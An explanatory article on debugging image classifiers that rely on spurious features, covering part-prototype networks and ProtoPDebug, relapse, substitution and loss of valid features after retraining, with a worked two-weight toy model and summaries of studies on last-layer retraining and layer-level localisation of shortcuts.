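# Forgetting and relapse in model debugging: why corrected behaviour can return after further training

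## Spurious features, corrections and the ways a correction can fail

Model debugging means finding out which input features a trained machine-learning model relies on, and changing the model where it relies on the wrong ones. The wrong ones are usually spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every training photograph of one seabird, the Crested Auklet, contains a blue square, and the classifier learns the square. It then misclassifies photographs of auklets without the square, and photographs of other species, such as the Laysan Albatross, with it.

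A person who notices this can correct the model, for example by deleting the component that responds to blue squares and training the rest a little more. But further training can restore the model's reliance on the square, replace it with reliance on another spurious feature, or erase features of the bird that the model had correctly learned.

The auklet case is a schematic drawing, but Bontempelli and colleagues also tested a version of it in an experiment. They took five species from CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and pasted a coloured square at a random position onto the training images of three of them, using a different colour for each. The test images had no squares. After 15 epochs (passes through the training data), corrected and uncorrected classifiers both scored almost perfectly on the training images, but their scores on the test images differed. A good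 score on data that still contain the square is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped using it.

Terminology varies between papers, which also use "shortcut", "confounder" or "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, proposes a common definition. A correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. For example, the water behind a waterbird is spurious if the task is to name the kind of bird but relevant if the task is to name the habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection creates, like a photographer's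 signature on the pictures of one class. More careful collection can remove the signature, but a representative sample of waterbird pictures will still show water.

### How a part-prototype network reaches a decision

The auklet classifier is a part-prototype network, which scores each class by comparing parts of an image with typical parts it has learned. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design as ProtoPNet. The network works in three stages.

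The backbone, a stack of convolutional layers usually pre-trained on other images, turns the photograph into a coarse grid of vectors. In the bird experiments of Bontempelli and colleagues, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128 numbers for each of the 49 image parts.

Next come the part-prototypes. Each is a vector of the same length, tied to one class; Chen and colleagues gave every species ten of them, Bontempelli and colleagues two. For every part-prototype the network computes the distance *d* to each image part and converts it into an activation:

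$$\mathrm{act} = \log(d^2+1) - \log(d^2+\varepsilon)$$

The small positive constant ε keeps the activation finite when the match is exact. The activation is about 0.7 at a distance of 1, about 4.6 at 0.1, and at 0 it reaches its maximum of log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for an ε of 10⁻⁸. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 activations, which measures how strongly the typical part is present anywhere in the picture. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on the head of its own species and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to distances of roughly 0.14 and 0.55. Because only the maximum counts, a square that changes position from image to image can activate a part-prototype as strongly as one that is always in the same corner.

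A weighted sum then produces the class scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. During the main phase of training, each part-prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose one auklet part-prototype lies at a distance of 0.1 from the blue square. On a marked albatross, the square alone adds 4.6 to the auklet score and subtracts 2.3 from the albatross score. The real features of the albatross have to make up this difference of 6.9.

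Training adjusts the backbone and the part-prototypes together so as to minimise

$$\ell = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_c\,\ell_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda_s\,\ell_{\mathrm{sep}}$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cls}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\in P_{y_i},\; q\in Q(x_i)} \lVert p-q\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\notin P_{y_i},\; q\in Q(x_i)} \lVert p-q\rVert^2$$

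Here *n* is the number of training images, *Q(xᵢ)* is the set of parts of image *xᵢ*, and *P* with the subscript *yᵢ* is the set of part-prototypes for the image's true class. Cross-entropy penalises wrong predictions. The clustering term falls when each image has at least one part close to at least one part-prototype of its own class. The separation term falls when the parts of an image are far from the part-prototypes of all other classes. The factors λ weight the clustering and separation terms; Bontempelli and colleagues used 0.5 for clustering and 0.08 for separation.

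A part-prototype that matches the blue square does well on every term of this loss. The square appears in all auklet images and looks the same in each, so the prototype brings the clustering term for auklets close to zero. A prototype that matches the bird's head can hardly do this, because pose and lighting vary between images. No other species has the square, so the separation term is satisfied too, and the square predicts the training label without error. The loss does not distinguish a square from a beak, and once the model relies on the square, learning a genuine auklet feature as well would reduce the loss very little.

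After this phase, Chen and colleagues train only the weights of the final sum. They add a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network depends less on reasoning such as "this is an auklet because it is not a gull".

### What a person can see

A part-prototype is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it stands for a beak or a square. Projection solves this by periodically replacing each part-prototype with the vector of the nearest image part from any training image of the same class. Projection is a separate step because, as *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) explains, gradient descent cannot optimise the loss while keeping every part-prototype exactly equal to some real part. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a confident correct prediction unchanged as long as it moves the part-prototypes only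 a little.

After projection, each part-prototype has a source image. To display the part-prototype, the software computes its activation at every position of the source image's grid, stretches the resulting map to the size of the photograph, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5 per cent of values. If the rectangle contains a blue square, the viewer has found the fault. The method has another advantage over explanations fitted to a finished model, because class scores depend on the image only through the activations. A spurious feature can therefore influence the output only if some part-prototype responds to it, so inspecting all the part-prototypes ought to expose every spurious feature in use.

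In practice, part-prototype models expose somewhat less of their reasoning. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) points out that in most previously evaluated architectures, every vector in the grid depends on every pixel of the input, so the patch inside the rectangle may not be what produced the match. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, adds that people cannot tell from a match whether shape, colour or texture caused it, and that they find it hard to judge a part-prototype that stands for several things at once. A blue square on a photograph is easier to judge than a strip of sea under a seabird's wing.

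Bontempelli and colleagues also found that, on data with strong spurious features, projection pulled the part-prototypes closer to those features. This would have made the uncorrected network look worse than it was, so they switched projection off for their experiments. Their annotators judged each part-prototype by the training images that activated it most.

### One debugging round

Their tool, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds of inspection, feedback and fine-tuning. For each part-prototype, it shows a person the training images with the highest activation (five in the bird experiments, ten in one on chest X-rays), with the responsive area highlighted. If the area covers something irrelevant, the tool cuts out the box that holds 95 per cent of the activation, passes it through the backbone, and stores the resulting vector in the forbidden set. If the part-prototype looks especially good, its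 cut-out goes into the valid set instead. The person can forbid a feature for one class or for all of them. Snow, for example, is a bad cue for "wolf" but a fair one for "winter", so forbidding it for all classes would remove a feature the network should keep.

The network then trains again on the loss given above plus a forgetting loss, which penalises activation on the forbidden set, and a remembering loss, which rewards activation on the valid set. The next round begins with a new inspection, and the procedure stops when the person finds no more spurious features.

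The inspection takes people little effort. In an online experiment with unaltered bird photographs, ten new lay participants in each round judged whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96 per cent of the time. At least eight in ten participants saw only background in 19 of the 97 patches in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third.

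### Relapse, substitution and lost features

A correction can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Relapse is the return of reliance on the same spurious feature after a correction. For example, the corrected auklet classifier stops using the blue square, then starts again after further training. If the person only deleted the part-prototype that responded to the square, nothing prevents another from moving onto it. Establishing a relapse requires two measurements, one straight after the correction and one after the later training, because otherwise a correction that never fully worked looks the same. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports an incomplete correction of this kind, in which 6.3 per cent of the part-prototypes in a network corrected with ProtoPDebug still responded to spurious patches despite the user's feedback.

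Substitution is reliance on a different spurious feature after the first has been corrected. In the experiment with unaltered photographs, the first inspection found part-prototypes that matched branches for two species and the sky for a third. Most of these did not return after the feedback, but the sea now appeared as a cue for another species. Bontempelli and colleagues treat it only as a possibility that earlier corrections bring out such features. Settling this would require a network trained equally long without the feedback. The person debugging faces the same problem either way, because a forbidden set that lists branches and sky does not cover the sea.

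The remaining failure is the loss of valid features. During fine-tuning, the network stops using the square and picks up no new spurious feature, but it also loses features it had learned for the auklet's head or bill.

Three measurements distinguish these cases. To test for the old cue, one can add the blue square to other birds, remove it from auklets, and count how many predictions change. To test for other cues, one can inspect the part-prototypes again or alter the rest of the picture, as Bontempelli and colleagues did when they cut birds out of test images and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other species. The third measurement is accuracy on images without the square. The table lists the cases separately, but a real network can have more than one of these problems at a time.

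| Failure | Reliance on the old cue | Reliance on other spurious cues | Accuracy on data without the old cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | Falls after the correction, then rises again | Little change | Drops back towards its level before the correction |
| Substitution | Stays low | Rises | Holds up if the test data contain the new cue, drops if they do not |
| Loss of valid features | Stays low | Little change | Drops |

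Substitution is the easiest failure to miss. If a network has learned to rely on the sea instead of the square, it will pass a test on unmarked images as long as the test photographs show auklets over the sea, as the training photographs did. Only changing the background will reveal the fault.

### Two senses of "forgetting"

The word "forgetting" names both a goal and an accident in this literature. In "forgetting loss" it is the goal: the network should stop responding to the blue square. Catastrophic forgetting is the accident, the unwanted loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something else. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, credit McCloskey and Cohen with the first formal account of it, and they count the removal of biased information among the beneficial kinds of forgetting. For the harmful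 kind they give a measure over a sequence of *T* tasks:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(L(\theta_T, X_t) - L(\theta_t, X_t)\bigr)$$

*L(θₜ, Xₜ)* is the result on the test set of task *t* just after the network has learned that task, and *L(θ_T, Xₜ)* is the result on the same test set at the end of training. If *L* is an error, a positive *F* means the network has become worse at what it learned earlier.

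*F* can rise whether the forgetting is wanted or unwanted. In debugging, the original training is task 1 and the correction is task 2. If the test set for task 1 consists of auklets with blue squares, a network that no longer relies on the square may well make more errors on those images, so *F* rises even though the correction worked. If the test auklets are unmarked, a rise in *F* suggests that the correction did real damage. Anyone using *F* in debugging therefore has to decide beforehand which features the network should keep, and choose the test images accordingly.

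Relapse is worth distinguishing from catastrophic forgetting, even though one could describe it as catastrophic forgetting of the correction. A relapse usually has a cause in the data. The squares, for example, are still in the training images, and relying on them still lowers the loss. A network can forget the auklet's bill even when nothing in the data favours forgetting it, merely because later updates changed the weights that encoded it.

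## Why further training brings a removed feature back

Gradient descent moves each parameter of a network in whatever direction lowers the training loss, regardless of why the parameter has its present value. If a person has just set the network's weight on the blue square to zero, the next update will raise it again as long as a higher weight lowers the loss.

A corrected network can be expected to relapse if using the removed feature would still lower the loss on the training data, the network can still detect the feature, and no term in the loss penalizes its use.

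A correction often leaves all three conditions in place. Deleting the part-prototype for the blue square does not remove the squares from the photographs, change the loss, or stop the backbone from representing squares. Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pre-trained layers in their experiments, so those layers produced the same output for a blue square before and after the correction.

### A model with two weights

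A model small enough to solve exactly shows how this happens. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published experiment.

The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. The model has two inputs. The spurious input *s* equals *y* in all the training data, like a coloured square that never misses. The valid input *v* is *y* plus noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, like the features of a bird that vary with pose and light. The model predicts *as* + *bv*, and its mean squared error on the training data is

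$$L(a,b) = (1-a-b)^2 + 0.25\,b^2$$

The first term measures how far the two weights together are from reproducing the label. The second is the noise that enters through the valid input. Without correction, training ends at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the loss is zero and the model does not use the valid input.

Now suppose a person forces *a* to 0. The best valid weight is then 0.8, because a weight of 1 would let in too much noise, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The correction has worked, since the model no longer uses *s* and its loss is the same with or without the cue.

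Then the person releases *a* and goes on training. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2(1-a-b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2(1-a-b) + 0.5\,b$$

At *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, the gradient is zero for the valid weight *b* and −0.4 for the spurious weight *a*. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so *a* starts to grow. The table shows both weights over time under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. "Cue absent" means *s* = 0, like an auklet without its square, and "cue reversed" means *s* = −*y*, like an albatross with one.

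| Time | Spurious weight *a* | Valid weight *b* | Training loss | Loss, cue absent | Loss, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.85 | 3.34 |

The training loss improves steadily during the relapse, so it can't be used alone to detect the problem. Testing on data without the cue does reveal the relapse, but late. At time 1, the loss on that data has risen only from 0.20 to 0.22, although the spurious weight has already moved almost a quarter of the way back. The loss with the cue reversed has more than doubled by then, so adding the old cue to examples of the wrong class is a more sensitive test.

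Once *s* supplies the label, the valid input *v* contributes little except noise, so training reduces its weight even though *v* is as informative as before. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning in image classifiers into the same two processes, the promotion of a spurious feature and the degradation of the features that matter for the task. A model that relapses can therefore also lose valid features.

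The size of the gradient on the spurious weight depends on how much error the valid input leaves. If the noise has variance σ², the gradient just after the correction is −2σ²/(1 + σ²), which is −1 for a variance of 1 and about −0.02 for a variance of 0.01. With no noise, the gradient is zero and the spurious weight stays where the person set it, even though the cue still predicts every label. A cue therefore causes a relapse only if it correlates with the label and also reduces error that the rest of the model leaves.

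### A penalty holds the weight down only while it lasts

Instead of forcing the spurious weight to zero once, one can add a penalty λ*a*² to the loss and keep training. The minimum then lies at

$$a = \frac{1}{1+5\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{4\lambda}{1+5\lambda}$$

The spurious weight is 0.17 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. No finite λ makes it zero, because at *a* = 0 the penalty's gradient, 2λ*a*, is zero, while the gradient of the data loss is still −0.4. The weight grows until the two gradients cancel.

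A weight of 0.02 does little harm. With λ = 10, the loss on data without the cue is 0.20 to two decimals, the same as after the forced zero. But the penalty barely changes how strongly the data push the weight up. At the balance point, the data's gradient on the spurious weight is −0.33 for λ = 1 and −0.39 for λ = 10. If a later training run drops the penalty, the weight starts to grow again about as fast as it did when the person released it from zero. Dropping the penalty is an easy mistake when one team corrects a model and another fine-tunes it months later with a standard loss.

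### What the later data contain

The same release is harmless if using the cue no longer lowers the loss on the later data. For example, if no later example contains the cue, *s* is always 0, so the spurious weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and a weight corrected to 0 stays there.

However, a weight that has already relapsed stays where it is too. Suppose training stops at time 5 in the table and continues on data without the cue. The valid weight climbs back to 0.8, and the loss on such data returns to 0.20, exactly its value after the original correction. Yet the spurious weight is still 0.70, and the loss with the cue reversed is still 0.98. A clean dataset can hide a relapse in this way without undoing it. (Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would slowly wear the spurious weight down.)

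Data in which the cue appears at random have a stronger effect. If *s* is +1 or −1 independently of the label, any weight on it only adds error. This error appears in the loss as a term *a*², so under gradient flow the weight *a* decays as e⁻²ᵗ, from 0.70 to less than 0.10 within one unit of time. Most real datasets lie between a perfect cue and a random one. The spurious weight settles at 0.125 if the cue agrees with the label in 75 per cent of cases, and at 0.51 if it agrees in 95 per cent.

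*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes what looks like this dependence on the data in a system that edits its own training images. A small network called a lens is trained together with the classifier. Before the images reach the classifier, the lens paints over simple features that the classifier responds to. The system sometimes oscillated during training. Once the lens had removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped responding to it, and the lens then stopped removing it. This put the shortcut back in the images, where the classifier could learn it again.

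### Deleting a part-prototype and training the rest

Fine-tuning a part-prototype network after deleting the part-prototype that matches the square can lead one of the others to learn to match it instead. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore call this obvious correction very fragile.

Training strongly rewards moving a remaining auklet part-prototype closer to the square. Suppose its distance from the square falls from 1 to 0.1. Its activation on every marked auklet rises from about 0.7 to about 4.6. With the fixed weights of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, the auklet's lead over each other species grows by about 5.9. The clustering term also improves. Because this term does not depend on the predictions, it keeps rewarding a close match to the square even when the network already classifies every training image correctly. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the pull disappears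 once the valid input leaves no error.

Unlike a weight in the two-weight model, however, the part-prototype first has to reach the square. Each part-prototype's activation, clustering distance and separation distance depend only on the image part nearest to it. A part-prototype that is nearer to the auklet's head than to the square in every training image therefore receives no gradient from the square. If a part-prototype matches nothing in particular, the square will be the nearest part in some images and will pull the part-prototype towards itself. Because the square looks alike in all of those images, the pulls point the same way, while the pulls from differently posed birds partly cancel. Relapse after deletion is therefore most likely where the surviving part-prototypes are poor.

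Bontempelli and colleagues argue that re-acquisition happens but did not measure it. They report no run in which they deleted a part-prototype, trained the others without a forgetting loss, and found the square again. The closest measured case comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models.

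When Lo and colleagues deleted the neurons that represented place names in DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, its F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and to 0.928 after eight. The researchers ranked the neurons again and found that neurons in earlier layers now represented place names. Many of these neurons had responded to related concepts before the deletion. Similarly, a part-prototype that already lies near the square has the shortest distance to move.

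The F1 scores alone are limited evidence that the place-name concept returned. They cover all kinds of names, and removing half the neurons damages far more than one concept, so the recovery partly reflects the whole task. In another of the models, DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing equally many neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. It is therefore doubtful that the ranking had found the neurons this model depended on. The second ranking is better evidence that the concept itself moved. Place names are also a valid feature for this task, so the experiment shows relearning and not the relapse of a spurious cue. But gradient descent can restore a spurious cue in the same way if the cue lowers the loss.

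Adding a loss term that opposes the removed feature seems to block its return. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) trained a part-prototype network on all 200 bird species, with 2,000 part-prototypes. A program that had the outline of every bird simulated the user and rejected each part-prototype whose image patch lay entirely on the background, on average 206 of them. Further training then included a loss that repelled all part-prototypes from the rejected vectors. After one round, between 38 and 77 part-prototypes still matched only background, but none covered the same patch as before, so the network had substituted new background patches without returning to the old ones. They did not also retrain the part-prototypes without the repelling loss, so the experiment does not show how many would have returned to their old patches.

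### Freezing the rest

Another option is to delete the bad part-prototype, freeze all the others, and refit only the weights of the final sum. No part-prototype can then move onto the square. Bontempelli and colleagues object that this leaves the network with little to work with. A network that learned a strong cue had little reason to learn anything else, so its other part-prototypes tend to be poor, and refitting their weights cannot change what they match. (The two-weight model has no such difficulty, because its valid input comes ready-made and only needs a larger weight.)

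Bontempelli and colleagues trained networks with two part-prototypes per species on their five bird species, only three of which had pasted squares. In one class with a square, both part-prototypes matched it. The standard loss does not require the part-prototypes of a class to differ, and if all of them are spurious, deletion leaves the class with none. When the researchers added a term that pushes part-prototypes of the same class apart, one matched the square and the other matched something neither interpretable nor useful. They expect such a network to classify very poorly after deletion, but their evidence consists of activation maps from individual classes, and they give no accuracy for it.

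Two larger experiments found that freezing lowers accuracy only slightly. Gerstenberger and colleagues masked the roughly 206 background part-prototypes of their network and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy fell from 0.778 to 0.770, and refitting the last layer raised it to 0.776, which was not significantly different from the original. The repelling loss lowered accuracy more, to 0.749 after five rounds. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* reports a similar result for a network trained on 200 bird species, 100 of them marked with coloured squares. Users removed about 81 part-prototypes on average, and validation accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points without refitting but only 0.6 with it. However, a refit that only penalises the removed part-prototypes can leave them with some weight.

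One case in the same paper supports the objection. A skin-lesion classifier had 21 part-prototypes for seven classes, and removing nine of the prototypes raised its accuracy slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Removing a tenth, which also seemed to match something irrelevant, lowered accuracy to 57.9 per cent.

These results are compatible if the harm from freezing depends on how much the surviving part-prototypes have learned. Gerstenberger's network had ten prototypes per species, and about 90% of them overlapped the bird. The network with two per species and a perfect cue may have had none worth keeping. Refitting the last layer and testing on images without the cue would check this with little effort.

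However, high accuracy after freezing does not prove the correction is complete. Gerstenberger and colleagues kept every part-prototype whose patch overlapped the bird at all, and in the uncorrected network only 1,077 of the 2,000 had an overlap of at least 75 per cent. Some of those kept with less overlap may still have used the background, which also helps classify test photographs taken in the same habitats.

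Freezing the same part of every network is also unreliable. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* used counterfactual retraining to estimate how much each block of layers contributes to encoding spurious features and to forgetting valid ones. Neither process was confined to a single layer. Where the encoding took place depended strongly on the dataset and the architecture, so the paper recommends choosing which layers to freeze for each combination of dataset and architecture. Like a penalty, freezing protects the correction only during training runs that use it. If someone later fine-tunes the whole network on data that still contain the squares, the part-prototypes can move again.

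### Is iProto-Trex prone to relapse?

Bontempelli and colleagues apply their argument to iProto-Trex, an existing tool for text that lets users remove or swap bad prototypes. The tool has no forgetting loss and, they write, "hence is prone to relapse". They add that their own method would fix this.

In the tool described in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021), a pre-trained language model turns a text into vectors, and a classifier compares these with ten learned prototypes, which are whole texts or short sequences of words. A user who is sure what is wrong can remove, add or replace a prototype, and the tool then retrains only the classification layer. A user who merely dislikes a prototype can freeze the good ones and have the tool relearn the disliked one, starting from its present position or a new one.

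The risk of relapse differs between these options. After a removal, the other prototypes stay fixed, so none can drift onto the removed feature in that step. Relearning is riskier because nothing in the loss keeps the new prototype away from what the user rejected. The loss has a diversity term that pushes prototypes apart, but a deleted prototype no longer repels the others, so the term gives no protection after a removal. A soft form of replacement adds a loss that draws the old prototype towards a phrase the user has written. This holds that prototype in place while the extra loss is active, but does not constrain the other nine.

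Neither Bontempelli and colleagues, who did not run iProto-Trex, nor Friedrich and colleagues have tested the claim. On restaurant reviews, Friedrich and colleagues started from a long-winded prototype about bad customer service and tried each kind of feedback in turn. Accuracy was 93.64 per cent before the feedback and between 93.61 and 93.81 per cent after it. Relearning the prototype produced a different complaint about service. But the original prototype was redundant, not spurious, and they did not continue training afterwards to see whether it returned. A test could plant an irrelevant word in the negative reviews, remove the prototype that matches it, and then train all the prototypes again. If relapse occurred, inserting the word would make the model classify more positive reviews as negative after that training than just after the removal.

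## What a corrected network still encodes

A classifier that no longer uses the blue square may still detect it. Adding the square to images of other birds and counting how many predictions change tests only whether the network uses it. The usual way to test whether the network still represents the square is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen network's internal vectors and learns to tell images with the square from images without it. If the probe succeeds on new images, the vectors contain information about the square, even if the network doesn't use it for its predictions.

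Many corrections leave the square represented but unused, which makes it easy for later training to take it up again. A small extension of the two-weight model shows why. In that model the cue *s* reached the output through a single weight. Now let the network first detect the cue, with strength *c*, and then multiply the detector's output by the weight *a*. The prediction becomes *acs* + *bv*, and the loss is

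$$L(a,b,c) = (1-ac-b)^2 + 0.25\,b^2$$

The network's reliance on the cue is the product *ac*. The gradients on its two factors are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2(1-ac-b)\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -2(1-ac-b)\,a$$

Suppose a correction sets *a* to 0 but leaves the detector at *c* = 1, with *b* at 0.8. The gradient on *a* is −0.4, as before, and the reliance returns to a quarter of its original strength in about one unit of time. If the correction also weakens the detector, so that *a* and *c* are both 0.01, reaching that level takes more than ten units. If both are exactly 0, their gradients are also 0 and the reliance never returns, even though using the cue would still lower the loss.

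### Changing only the last layer

In a deep network, the last layer corresponds to *a* and the layers below it correspond to *c*. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that reliance on spurious features comes mostly from the last layer's weights. Researchers had often attributed it to the lower layers, which supposedly failed to learn the valid features.

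Their main test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 per cent of the landbirds in front of land. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which was 73.8 per cent. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 93.7 per cent. Even a network whose training images had never shown a bird on the "wrong" background scored 94 per cent on grey, against 38.4 per cent on the ordinary test images. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5 per cent, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background still swayed their predictions on ordinary images.

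To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all four combinations were equally common, and froze everything else. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. On CelebA, a collection of portraits in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset, because the average gave most weight to the combinations for which the cue is right.

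The corrected network differs from the uncorrected one only in its last layer, which in a two-class ResNet-50 has about 4,000 of the more than 20 million weights. Putting that layer's old weights back would restore the reliance on water. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test whether further training would also bring it back.

Their method also depends on the lower layers having learned the valid features. In another experiment, they placed a handwritten digit, the cue, above a second image showing the true class. When the cue matched the label in all training images, the networks scored zero on mismatched pairs. A new last layer could still recover the true class with high accuracy if the second image was a digit or a garment, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

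Later work supports part of this account. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks trained on synthetic data formed separate subnetworks for spurious and valid features, and that the spurious subnetwork survived even after the network had fully learned the valid features. However, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that no theory yet justifies assuming that standard training learns both kinds of feature, and proves that in one simple setting a perfectly correlated cue eventually suppresses the valid feature.

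Retraining a network's last layer can leave the intended and spurious signals mixed in the same neurons, according to Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. However, some of the neurons that the new layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No last-layer weight can separate the two signals in such a neuron, so correction is harder than it would be if separate subnetworks carried them. The evidence consists of example activation maps, which Le and colleagues concede may be inaccurate.

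After the correction, Le and colleagues' network recognised 98.6 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch, a much higher share than of those without. The original cue can't explain this, since a patch used to indicate a benign lesion. But the researchers had themselves pasted the patches onto the malignant images, including those used to train the new last layer, so the network may have substituted a new cue for the old one by learning to recognise pasted patches.

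### Which layers hold the cue

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* separates the layers' contributions by counterfactual retraining. Two copies of a network start from the same weights. The first trains on clean images, in which the cue appears at random. The second shares some blocks of layers with the first, so those blocks learn only from clean images. Its other blocks train on skewed versions of the same images, in which the cue almost always matches the class. Both copies then classify clean test images, and the difference in their errors measures the harm from training only the unshared blocks on skewed images. A second set of runs reverses the roles of clean and skewed data.

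In one case, a clearly visible digit in the corner of each photograph indicated the class. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an error rate of 4.3 per cent after clean training and 25.3 per cent after skewed training. The second to fourth of its six blocks accounted for 82 per cent of the encoding of the cue. The last block, which is the final layer, accounted for almost none of that encoding but for 76 per cent of what the paper calls forgetting of the valid features.

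"Forgetting" is a strong word for this. The paper defines the final layer's share of the harm as the part that disappears if only that layer trains on clean images. In the ResNet-18 example, this training would lower the error from 25.3 to about 9 per cent. The lower layers had therefore kept most of the valid features, as Kirichenko and colleagues would predict, and only the remaining quarter of the harm reflects a loss in those layers.

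The paper's figures also indicate how easily a network picks up a cue when its lower layers have learned from clean data. The table gives ranges across four architectures, as shares of the total harm that fully skewed training causes.

| Cue | Harm if only the final layer trains on skewed data | Harm if the final two blocks do | Harm removed if only the final layer trains on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
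| Digit on CIFAR-10 photographs | About 0% | 3–16% | 76–81% |
| Background in Waterbirds | 0–1% | 13–36% | 67–80% |
| Gender in CelebA | 0–18% | 60–77% | 67–88% |

When the lower layers were clean, a final layer trained on skewed data picked up very little of the cue in most cases. This suggests that a correction that changes the representation could protect a network whose users later retrain only its last layer. The protection weakens when later training also changes deeper layers, and for gender in portraits most of it is gone once two blocks can change. But these copies were trained side by side from the start, so none of them was corrected and then trained further.

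Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in where the networks encoded a cue. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the encoding of the digit, while the block before the final layer accounted for 59 per cent of the encoding of gender. The location of the forgetting depended mainly on the optimiser and on how consistently the cue matched the class.

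### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

Another way to correct a network is to fine-tune all of it on images without the cue. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) showed that the network can still rely on the cue almost as much as before. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a small box, whose position indicated the class, to between 60 and 90 per cent of the training images. Then they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the networks originally trained with boxes in 60 per cent of images. In the last column, the box indicates a different class from the one the image shows, and the value is the percentage of predictions that follow the box.

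| Correction | No box | Correct box | Random box | Follows box against image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The two-weight model predicts the failure of plain fine-tuning, since data without the cue leave the weight on it where it was. The same point probably explains why last-layer retraining did so much worse here than in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. Their balanced data contained the cue alongside the wrong class, so relying on it caused errors that training could reduce. (The networks and cues differed too, so this is not a controlled comparison.)

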